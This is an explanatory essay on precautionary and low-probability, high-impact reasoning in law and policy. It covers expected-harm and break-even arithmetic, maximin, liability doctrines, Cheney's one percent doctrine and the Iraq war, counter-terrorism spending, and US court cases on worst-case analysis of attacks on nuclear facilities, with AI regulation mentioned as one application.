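# Low-probability, high-impact reasoning as a basis for AI regulation and liability

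## The argument from unlikely catastrophe and the legal terms it meets

A low-probability, high-impact argument is the claim that a possible harm is large enough to justify precautions even if it is unlikely or its probability is unknown. People have made this argument about nuclear power, genetically modified crops, climate change, pandemics, terrorism and, more recently, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The one percent doctrine, which commentators attribute to former vice-president Dick Cheney, is an unusually blunt version from US security policy.

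Most of these arguments are aimed at governments, which can regulate, ban or prepare. Courts also decide who must guard against a risk when they order a company to stop or to pay for harm, but they ask different questions about probability.

### The premises

The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the argument to AI. Experts do not agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, they write, but generally accept that the probability is not zero; given the size of the harm, states have a duty under international law to reduce it. Written out in full, an argument of this kind runs:

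1. The harm would be vast or irreversible.
2. Its probability is not zero.
3. A particular precaution would lower that probability at a tolerable cost.
4. So someone, usually a government, should take the precaution.

The first premise must specify how large a harm counts as catastrophic. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Recent AI laws use it for much smaller harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A harm can also be irreversible without being vast, as with the loss of one beetle species. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators cannot yet judge its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later.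 When a harm is catastrophic, it recommends special precautions against the worst case.

The second premise is too easy to satisfy. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) discuss an objection by the philosopher Neil Manson, who compared the argument to Pascal's wager. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, then the mere possibility that the precaution itself leads to catastrophe is enough to forbid it. The premise therefore needs some evidence, but requiring too much would exclude the scientifically uncertain cases that people wanted the argument to cover.

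The third premise gets the least attention, although the argument depends on it most. A precaution can mean giving up the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it, and these differ greatly in how much people must spend or give up. Turner and Hartzell also point out a tension with the second premise. If nobody understands how an activity might cause the harm, it is hard to see how anyone could know which measures would prevent it.

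### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss is an expected harm of $10 million. It is tempting to conclude that any precaution costing less than $10 million is worth buying, but that holds only if the precaution removes the risk entirely. Suppose that a safety measure costs $4 million and cuts the probability by a quarter, from 10 in 10,000 to 7.5 in 10,000. It prevents $2.5 million of expected harm and costs more than it saves. With p₀ for the probability without the precaution, p₁ for the probability with it, L for the loss and C for the cost, the precaution pays when

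(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The same inequality gives the break-even probability, the lowest probability of harm at which a precaution is worth its cost. If the $4 million measure removed the whole risk, it would be worth buying at any probability above 1 in 2,500. If it removes only a quarter of the risk, the threshold rises to 1 in 625. If the precaution creates another risk, the expected harm from that risk is added to its cost.

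This arithmetic becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. Phillips-Robins cites a "minimum estimate" by the judge and scholar Richard Posner that puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that value, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million, but nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of something that has never happened. Tiny guessed probabilities can then outweigh well-documented benefits, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Phillips-Robins offers a partial answer. When an estimate is very noisy, a careful reasoner relies more on what she already knew about similar measures, so an extravagant claim may deserve less weight the more it promises. He also wants officials to make a plausible case in words alongside the numbers. This is a good defence against outlandish proposals, but it helps less with a new technology,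 where there may be few similar measures to draw on.

Expected harm also doesn't capture everything that people reasonably care about. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) gives an example in which most people would accept a sure loss of $20 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is only $19.80. People buy insurance for the same reason. This preference supports spending somewhat more than the expected harm to avoid a disaster, but it doesn't determine how much more.

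### When nobody can supply the probability

All of this assumes some value for p. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Many writers now call the second deep uncertainty. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote that roulette is not uncertain in this sense, but the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time are. For such things, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

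Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a middle ground he calls bounded uncertainty. Officials may know only that a probability lies between 1 and 5 percent, or only the range of the payoffs. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, officials can adopt it without knowing the exact benefits. But if a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, officials cannot use break-even reasoning to decide.

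Phillips-Robins thinks that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea for practical policymaking, because even doing nothing is a choice and every choice implies a bet about the odds. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and that this does not show the dogs never face real uncertainty. Both are partly right, because a decision implies a probability but that probability is not evidence about the world. An official who has to decide this week may have nothing better to go on, but a litigant who bears the burden of proof has to bring evidence beyond the probability her own choices imply.

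Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but he counts AI among the possible exceptions. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

### Maximin

One response to missing probabilities is to decide without them by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

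Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but carries a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug, and he takes this to refute the rule. But his example gives a probability, and careful defenders recommend maximin only where there is none. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, set four conditions for using it: reliable probabilities are unavailable; the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees; the rejected options include outcomes they cannot accept; and the threats are realistic.

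For AI, the second condition looks weakest. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing very large gains in money, health and safety, which few participants in the debate regard as trivial. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule generally a terrible idea for regulation but allows exceptions, for instance where the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

Maximin also fits badly with the third premise. Phillips-Robins observes that no available policy rules out a disastrous pandemic, so the worst outcome is the same under every policy and maximin cannot rank them. Most proposed AI precautions raise the same problem. Testing a model before release or guarding it against theft makes disaster less likely but not impossible, so a strict follower of maximin has no reason to prefer these measures to doing nothing. Only something close to a ban could change the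 worst case, and even that might not.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules which hold that people should not wait for proof of harm before guarding against it. The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The third premise is still needed here, because a measure that does not reduce the danger cannot be cost-effective. Principle 15 requires little else. As Turner and Hartzell note, a government that does nothing still complies if it gives some reason other than scientific uncertainty.

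A stronger form came out of a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, which the organisers described in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants dropped the limit to serious or irreversible damage and the reference to cost, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Ignorance therefore counts against the activity, whereas under the Rio wording it is only ruled out as an excuse for delaying precautions. How strict the rule is depends largely on what the proponent has to prove. The strictest of four versions distinguished by the legal scholar Richard Stewart prohibits an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it poses "no appreciable risk".

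Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids everything. A country that rejects nuclear power as unproven may burn more coal, which is also dangerous. A regulator who holds back a new medicine until its safety is certain leaves patients untreated. This is a serious objection to a universal principle, but it has less force against a rule for one named activity. Legislatures already require drug companies to show that new medicines are safe and effective, and they accept that this causes some delay.

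### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

States at Rio addressed liability separately, in Principle 13, where they undertook to develop national law on compensation for victims of environmental damage. Liability takes several forms, and the probability of harm matters differently in each.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else. A claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a loss the law compensates. The probability of harm bears mainly on breach, because reasonable care depends on how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and how burdensome the precaution would have been. An American test, the Hand formula, expresses that comparison as an inequality much like the one above.

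Strict liability is liability for harm caused, without proof that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous even when the operator takes great care. The claimant still has to prove causation and loss, and the judge has to agree that the activity belongs on the list. If those conditions are met, the operator is liable whether or not an omitted precaution would have been worth its cost.

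Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. American lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects and inadequate warnings. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. For design defects, many courts use the risk-utility test, in which they again weigh risk against cost by comparing the design with a reasonable alternative.

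### How likely the harm was, and how sure the court must be

The standard of proof is how sure a court must be of a fact. In civil cases it is usually "more likely than not", or above 50 percent. People easily confuse this with the probability of the harm, but a court can be quite sure that a small risk existed. Suppose a chemical tank had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding this year, and it explodes. The claimant has to persuade the court that, more likely than not, the risk was 1 in 1,000 and a reasonable owner would have done something about it. She does not have to show that an explosion was more likely than not, and the owner cannot defeat the claim by pointing out that explosions are rare.

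The two quantities meet on the issue of causation. In the earlier example, a measure would have cut the risk by a quarter. If the tank explodes without it, and the court has only the statistics, there is only a 25 percent chance that the measure would have prevented this explosion. The claimant may then lose even though leaving the measure out was careless. Evidence about the particular accident can save her claim, such as a broken valve that the measure would have replaced, and some courts have relaxed the causation requirement for patients who lost a chance of recovery. Still, a weak third premise both lowers the value of the precaution before an accident and makes causation harder to prove afterwards.

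### Regulation, injunctions and damages

The law can respond to an unlikely catastrophe by regulating the activity that might cause it, stopping that activity through an injunction, or awarding damages after harm occurs.

Regulation usually requires the least proof. A legislature can guard against a risk without showing that disaster is likely. Agencies have to give reasons, and in the United States they often have to compare costs and benefits, but they too may act on small probabilities. They may also decline to act, and Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances let them treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that precaution obliges states to regulate AI. Their argument depends on treating the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and they acknowledge contrary authority,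 including a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 called the matter unsettled.

An injunction is a court order to stop or change an activity. A claimant who seeks one before any harm has occurred has to prove a risk of future harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and marine mammals, the US Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A claimant who can show only a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm will therefore struggle to get one, unless the judge lets the size of the loss make up for its low probability.

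A claimant seeking damages does not have to show that the harm was likely, because it has already happened. The claimant has to prove who caused it and, in negligence, that a reasonable defendant would have prevented it. But some risks are uninsurable because the losses would be too large for any defendant or insurer to cover. A company that can pay at most $5 billion and runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $10 billion loss has an expected liability of $5 million for an expected harm of $10 million. If it considers only its own costs, it will reject a $6 million precaution that would have eliminated the risk.

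## The one percent doctrine in United States security policy

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan. A few weeks before the attacks, Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met there with a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that UTN, an organisation Mahmood helped found, had once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. The CIA did not know whether UTN had made al-Qaeda the same offer.

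The journalist Ron Suskind describes the briefing in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In a passage he read aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, also titled *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney responds that if there is a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists are helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, the government must "treat it as a certainty" when deciding what to do. Cheney adds that "it's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

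Officials normally estimate how likely a threat is and choose a response to match. Under Cheney's rule, they respond to any threat with a probability above 1 percent as they would to a proven one, whether the probability is 2 percent or 90 percent.

"Preponderance of the evidence" is also the American name for the civil standard of proof. Cheney's 1 percent similarly concerns how sure officials must be of a fact, in this case that the scientists are helping al-Qaeda. The chance of a nuclear attack is lower, because al-Qaeda would still have to obtain the material, build a bomb and deliver it. If there were a 1 percent chance of help, and such help led to an explosion one time in ten, the chance of an explosion by this route would be 1 in 1,000. Under Cheney's rule, officials treat the 1 percent chance of help as a certainty and don't consider how likely that help is to lead to an explosion.

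Suskind's book is the only source for the quotation. The book follows events largely through Tenet's eyes, according to a review in Commonweal, and Suskind himself writes that the CIA was fighting Cheney's circle over how to use intelligence. Retellings also differ on details, with Time mentioning one scientist at the campfire and the South China Morning Post's review, *The One Percent Doctrine*, mentioning two. None of this discredits the quotation, but a remark at one briefing is weaker evidence of government policy than a written directive would be.

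### The case for war in Iraq

The attitude behind the remark is much better documented than the remark itself. In September 2002 the administration published a National Security Strategy that promised action against emerging threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. President George W. Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) compare such statements with those of environmental campaigners and find nearly the same reasoning. They conclude that the strategy applied the precautionary principle to terrorism, although the administration rejected that principle for climate change and food safety.

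The administration also shifted the burden of proof, as strong versions of the principle do. During the 1990s, the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before taking further action. By early 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell was telling the Security Council that Saddam Hussein had to show he had none. It is hard to see how he could have, since disclosing some weapons would have raised suspicions of more, and American officials treated Iraq's denials as stonewalling. UN inspectors returned in 2002 and found nothing, but this did not persuade US intelligence agencies. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later complained that the administration had treated weapons that were "unaccounted for" as "existing".

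Later inquiries found that Iraq did not have the weapons and that the evidence for them had been poor. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had essentially destroyed its weapons capacity soon after the 1991 Gulf War and closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that most key judgments in the main pre-war intelligence estimate were overstated or unsupported, though it found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to exaggerate. A presidential commission called the US intelligence agencies' pre-war judgments "dead wrong". In Britain, Lord Butler's review found that the government's published dossier had left out many of the caveats in the underlying intelligence.

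WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006) reports Suskind's view that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the war. Other writers dispute how much it mattered. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes that the administration plainly did not treat every one percent threat as a certainty. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stern and Wiener quote, thought that even the inflated estimates put the danger too low to explain the war, and believed that the aim was to spread democracy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books under the same title, suggests that the United States went to war to show what happens to a regime that defies it.

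Waldron also argues, against Suskind, that officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have weapons would mostly have put the chance far above 1 percent, perhaps at one in three or one in five. Taking a threat seriously at those odds requires no special rule. In public, officials claimed even more confidence, and Tenet told Bush that the case was a "slam dunk". They were mostly overstating the probability, whereas under the one percent doctrine officials would act even if it were low.

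The doctrine may still have had an indirect effect. The Senate committee found that those who instructed intelligence collectors assumed Iraq had the weapons and never asked them to establish whether it did. The doctrine could explain this if it meant that the answer would not change the response, but the committee attributed it to groupthink, which would also explain it.

However much the doctrine influenced policy, the administration applied it selectively. Bertram (2008) notes in *The one per cent doctrine* that climate change was also potentially catastrophic, but the administration did not treat it as if it were certain. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* argues more generally that because uncertainty is everywhere, principles about risk cannot determine which risks a government acts on, and existing political preferences determine this instead.

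### Hidden enemies and missing frequencies

The best argument for the rule is that terrorists and hostile governments hide what they are doing. Engineers who find no cracks in a bridge have good evidence that it is sound, but a spy agency that finds no weapons programme may have missed one that was well concealed. The political scientist Peter Feaver lists eleven episodes, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed. His list includes only underestimates, so it cannot show how often agencies overestimate a programme, as they did with Iraq in 2003, but it does show that a low official estimate is weak reassurance.

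Past frequencies don't help much in estimating the probability of a terrorist attack. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon, so there is no rate to calculate. There is a record of more common kinds of attack, but terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt to defenses. Stern and Wiener note that terrorists found other ways to attack planes when airports installed metal detectors, and turned to larger explosives when governments put concrete barriers around embassies.

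Acting too late is also dangerous. Deterrence works poorly against people who intend to die in the attack, and a government cannot undo a nuclear explosion. Before the Iraq war, Kenneth Pollack, who supported the invasion, argued that the choice was between a war whose costs might be significant and a later one whose costs might be unimaginable. If a threat is growing, the enemy may acquire a nuclear weapon while the government waits for better evidence.

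Stern and Wiener accept much of this. In their example, an attack that would kill 500,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is 5,000 deaths a year. They would give this harm extra weight because people mind one enormous disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Sunstein also concedes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that spending to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense.

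These are good reasons to spend heavily on a one percent threat, but not to treat it as certain. The figure of 5,000 deaths a year is 500,000 multiplied by the 1 percent probability. If policymakers treated the threat as certain, they would count all 500,000 deaths, and hardly any response would look too expensive.

### What a one percent threat is worth

Suppose that a security measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of an attack that would cause $50 billion of damage. If p is the yearly chance without the measure, the measure prevents an expected loss of

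p/2 × $50 billion = p × $25 billion.

The benefit equals the cost when p is 4 percent a year. At 1 percent, the benefit is $0.25 billion, and the government spends four times what the protection is worth. An official who treats the 1 percent as a certainty will put the benefit at $25 billion, a hundred times too high, and think the measure is a bargain.

A defender of the measure could fairly answer that $50 billion is too low for a nuclear attack. At a 1 percent chance, the measure breaks even at $200 billion in damage, which a nuclear explosion in a large city could plausibly exceed. But this defence uses the probability instead of discarding it, and critics can challenge its damage figure.

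Cheney's rule does the least damage when the response requires few resources. Questioning Mahmood and searching UTN's offices would have been worthwhile whether the probability was 1 percent or 100 percent, so treating the threat as certain led to the same decision as weighing its probability. In November 2001, the rule may simply have been a forceful way of telling the CIA to follow up a frightening report. But when officials use the same reasoning to justify a response as large as an invasion, it no longer leads to the same decision as weighing the probability.

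Agencies also receive many such reports. If an agency receives a hundred unrelated reports, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is true, so ignoring them all would be reckless. But treating all hundred as certain gives the agency no way to decide which to pursue first. Waldron makes this complaint about the large numbers of soldiers sent to Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, after analysts suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding map coordinates in digital pictures. He compares the security agencies to a patient who sees threats in every pattern and has to run in all directions at once.

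### Homeland security spending

By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before September 11. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, used break-even analysis to test whether the increase was worth the money. They made assumptions that favoured the spending: older measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and the new money had removed another 45 percent of the original risk. Even so, they found that 1,667 attacks like the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010, or more than four a day, would have to occur each year with no security at all for the extra spending to be justified.

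This result depends heavily on the size of the attack, since Mueller and Stewart's figures imply a loss of about $100 million per attack. If the spending prevented 45 percent of attacks costing $5 trillion each, it would break even at one such attack every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that preventing nuclear attacks could justify the budget, but argue that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should pay for tracking nuclear material and for sting operations against smugglers, because most of the current money goes to protective measures that would do little against an atomic bomb. This seems right, because the size of one disaster cannot justify a precaution that mainly guards against another.

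Mueller and Stewart's historical argument is less convincing. By their figures, terrorism killed 3,292 people in the United States between 1970 and 2012, a yearly risk of about 1 in 4 million for each person. Regulators usually accept risks that small. But 2,982 of those deaths, about nine-tenths, occurred in 2001. Mueller and Stewart regard the September 11 attacks as an aberration, and they may be right, but an average dominated by one year is little help in estimating how often such a year will occur.

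Supporters also reply that the spending is the reason so few people die from terrorism. Mueller and Stewart find this a considerable stretch. Their best evidence is that Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much on domestic security and have similarly low death rates from terrorism. The comparison is imperfect because the United States may attract more ambitious attackers, but it weakens the case that the last tens of billions of dollars keep deaths so low.

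### Probability neglect

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) may explain why treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty can seem natural. Sunstein argues that when people feel strong emotions about a bad outcome, they focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He thinks this "probability neglect" affects officials as well as voters, who then demand laws against vivid but very unlikely dangers.

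In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report two experiments in which people's responses to a frightening risk barely changed with its probability. In one, people read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water and stated what they would pay to remove the risk. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people named the payment they would want for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock, and they asked for about the same whether the chance of the shock was 1 percent or 100 percent. This closely matches Cheney's rule of treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty, though a laboratory shock is very different from a decision about nuclear terrorism.

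Unlike the people in these experiments, who seem to have overlooked the probability, Cheney named it and deliberately set it aside. A defender could say that he was guarding against the opposite mistake of dismissing the risk. Stern and Wiener note that people tended to dismiss the chance of a catastrophic attack before September 11, since few could recall one, and to exaggerate it afterwards. A rule that forced officials to act might have been useful in the summer of 2001, when warnings about al-Qaeda were among many they had to consider. By November the public and the government were already frightened, and the same rule pushed them further in that direction.

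Supporters of the doctrine could interpret "one percent" as meaning that the probability is unknown, and then defend the doctrine with maximin, which Sunstein allows in that case. But maximin would have required officials to consider the worst outcome of invading Iraq as well as that of leaving Saddam Hussein in power.

Other critics object to any reasoning from what is merely possible. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), argues that such reasoning covers only half of a cost-benefit comparison and can support any position or its opposite. He also thinks it rewards ignorance, since the less people know, the more disasters they can imagine. The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Invitation to Terror* (2007), describes a wider shift from asking what is likely to happen to asking what could go wrong.

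Lee Clarke, also a sociologist, popularised "possibilistic" thinking in *Worst Cases* (2006) and defends it. He argues that organisations neglect disasters that are very unlikely according to their models, and that imagining these disasters in detail helps people prepare. He recommends this as a supplement to thinking about probabilities. His position answers many of Schneier and Furedi's objections, but it does not justify Cheney's rule, which disregards the probability once it has passed the threshold. Clarke's approach would let an emergency planner imagine a nuclear explosion and stock hospitals for one without believing that it is coming.

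### Precautions that carry risks of their own

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein bases his case against strict precaution on the dangers that precautions create. He applies this argument to Cheney's one percent doctrine in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). According to Waldron, Sunstein's main complaint is that the doctrine takes too little account of the costs of the response, including the "substitute risks" that a precaution creates or increases. City Journal's review of the book gives the example of closing America's borders because a cargo ship might carry a nuclear weapon. This would deepen poverty in other countries and might itself cause thousands of deaths.

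Treating a small risk as certain makes such side effects easy to overlook. Suppose the $1 billion measure also adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of another $50 billion disaster. If the true risk of attack is 1 percent, the measure removes half a point of risk and adds half a point, so it achieves nothing. But an official who treats the attack as certain thinks she is cutting the risk from 100 percent to 50, and half a point looks trivial by comparison. If the side effect rises to a full point, the rule requires her to treat that disaster as certain too, so it both requires and forbids the measure.

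Stern and Wiener list the side effects of invading Iraq. By June 2005 the Iraq Body Count project had recorded roughly 24,000 civilian deaths, while a household survey published in *The Lancet* estimated 100,000 or more by October 2004. Many specialists expected the occupation to help al-Qaeda recruit. It also tied down American forces that might have been needed elsewhere. The false alarm made other governments less likely to believe the next warning.

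In their most striking example, an invasion could cause a government to use its weapons of mass destruction before losing them, or give terrorists a chance to steal them in the confusion. This danger would have been greatest if the Bush administration had been right about Iraq's weapons. The invaders found no such weapons, but Iraqi authorities later reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that the International Atomic Energy Agency had specifically warned the United States to guard.

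Stern and Wiener conclude that uncertainty about a threat does not rule out a precaution, but that even a real threat does not automatically justify one, because the precaution may make things worse. Much of the argument about Iraq, before and after the invasion, was only about whether the weapons existed. It should also have been about whether invading was a good way to deal with them.

Supporters of the war could also point to benefits. A 2003 study by Davis and colleagues estimated that removing Saddam Hussein would save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year, and found that war compared well with continued containment. It forecast that the war would cost $125 billion and cause 35,000 deaths over about 30 years. Two years after the invasion, Wallsten and Kosec already counted $268 billion in costs and roughly 32,000 deaths. A formal cost-benefit analysis would therefore not necessarily have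 prevented the war, since an optimistic analyst could have produced one that favoured invasion. But because Davis and colleagues gave specific numbers, other people could check their forecast.

### Review before action

Stern and Wiener propose a White House body that would review major counter-terrorism measures in advance, as the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs already reviews health and environmental rules. They found no public sign of a similar review for military action. Some supporters of preventive war might accept the principle behind such a review. John Yoo, who had served in Bush's Justice Department, argued that self-defence should permit strikes against uncertain threats. He proposed judging such strikes by the probability and size of the attack, the effectiveness of the strike and its costs. Yoo's test would still allow a government to start a preventive war, but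 not to treat a 1 percent chance as a certainty.

Analysis takes time, and an enemy may strike before officials finish it. Stern and Wiener reply to this objection that officials can analyse likely situations in advance and update the results in a crisis. They add that the depth of the review should depend on how urgent the decision is and how much damage a mistake would do. A report of a bomb already on its way might allow only a few minutes' thought, but the American and British governments spent months on diplomacy and UN resolutions before invading Iraq.

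## Court cases on reactor attacks and particle colliders

Since 1970, environmental law has had something like the advance review that Stern and Wiener wanted for counter-terrorism. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency that plans a major action with significant environmental effects must first publish an environmental impact statement describing those effects and the alternatives. The act doesn't oblige the agency to choose the safest option, or even a sensible one. In the Supreme Court's words, it prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Opponents can sue if the statement leaves something out, so judges sometimes have to decide whether it should have covered a disaster that will probably never happen.

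### The worst-case rule

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, adopted a regulation for effects that nobody could predict. If an agency lacked important information and could not get it, or could get it only at exorbitant cost, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to provide a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was. The Council added the part about improbability after some commenters complained that remote dangers would get too much attention.

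The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals applied the regulation in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a dispute over an oil terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers had issued permits that would bring supertankers of up to 320,000 tons into a bay where tankers averaged 50,000 tons. In its impact statement, the Corps modelled an average spill for 24 hours, then concluded that even a substantial spill would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club wanted the Corps to analyse a supertanker losing its entire cargo.

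The Corps replied that the event was too remote. The judges held that the regulation applied because information was missing, even if the event was remote. The Corps had to describe the disaster, say how unlikely it was, and consider both. The judges also rejected the trial judge's demand for an accurate forecasting method, because the regulation applied specifically when no such method existed. The analysis had to start from known facts, such as the bay's tides and currents, but its projections from them could be rough. Once it had completed the analysis, the Corps could still issue the permits.

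This was a mild form of precaution, because it made ignorance a reason for disclosure and left the decision to the agency. But while a ship's capacity limits the size of a spill, many other hazards have no natural worst case. Also in 1983, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, required a worst-case analysis of forest herbicides because scientists could not rule out that the herbicides caused cancer at low doses. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) worried that court decisions were pushing agencies beyond the "rule of reason", under which an impact statement has to cover only what is feasible and useful to discuss.

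The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) then dropped the worst-case requirement. The new regulation required an agency that lacked information to say so, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the foreseeable effects by generally accepted methods. The agency still had to cover low-probability catastrophic effects if the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, interprets this as a threshold of probability, but the wording fits a threshold of evidence better. An agency would then have to cover a one-in-a-million accident that engineers understand, but not a disaster that somebody rates at one in ten without being able to explain how it would happen.

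The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses anyway. It held that the duty came from NEPA itself, so the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) could not repeal it (Masterman 1989, *Worst Case Analysis*). The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest. It accepted CEQ's reason for the change, that the old rule distorted decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

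### Two courts on attacks against nuclear plants

In December 2001 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks at Diablo Canyon, its plant on the Californian coast. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused. It said that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that an analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk, that the group was really asking for a worst-case analysis, and that security secrets should not be discussed in a public process.

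In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit found all of these reasons inadequate. An analyst can work out how attackers might approach, which weapons they might use, where the casks are weak and how much radiation might escape without putting a number on the chance of an attack. The NRC was already doing this kind of work. Since 1977 it had required plants to prepare for a specified attacking force, and in 1983 it had recommended qualitative expert judgment for accidents on which data were scarce. The judges concluded that an agency can do a "low probability-high consequence analysis without quantifying the precise probability of risk".

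The judges also distinguished between an unlikely event and a worst case. The group wanted to know the range of effects a successful attack could have, from moderate to most extreme. Secrecy might justify withholding parts of the study from the public, but not refusing to do the study.

The judges' reasoning was weaker when they decided that an attack was not "remote and highly speculative". They relied largely on the NRC's own behaviour, arguing that an agency conducting a "top to bottom" security review could not call the threat remote. But people sensibly guard against remote events if the damage would be large enough, so precautions are weak evidence that an event is likely. Two years earlier the same court had held that the Navy's precautions against a missile accident did not by themselves require an impact statement about such an accident. The security review does show that the NRC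 thought the risk worth its attention, and the court needed little more than that, because it required a study of any risk that was "not insignificant".

Pacific Gas and Electric asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department's brief, *Pacific Gas & Electric v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, raised the question of whether the NRC must consider an attack even if the risk is too hard to quantify to inform its decision. The justices declined to hear the case. The NRC then wrote a supplemental assessment, which Mothers for Peace also challenged, and the Ninth Circuit denied the petition in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the 2006 precedent to a Navy site in downtown San Diego and found that the Navy had studied a possible attack well enough.

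New Jersey raised a similar issue when the owner of the Oyster Creek reactor sought to run it for another 20 years. The state wanted the NRC to analyse an attack by aircraft, but the Third Circuit ruled against it on two independent grounds in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

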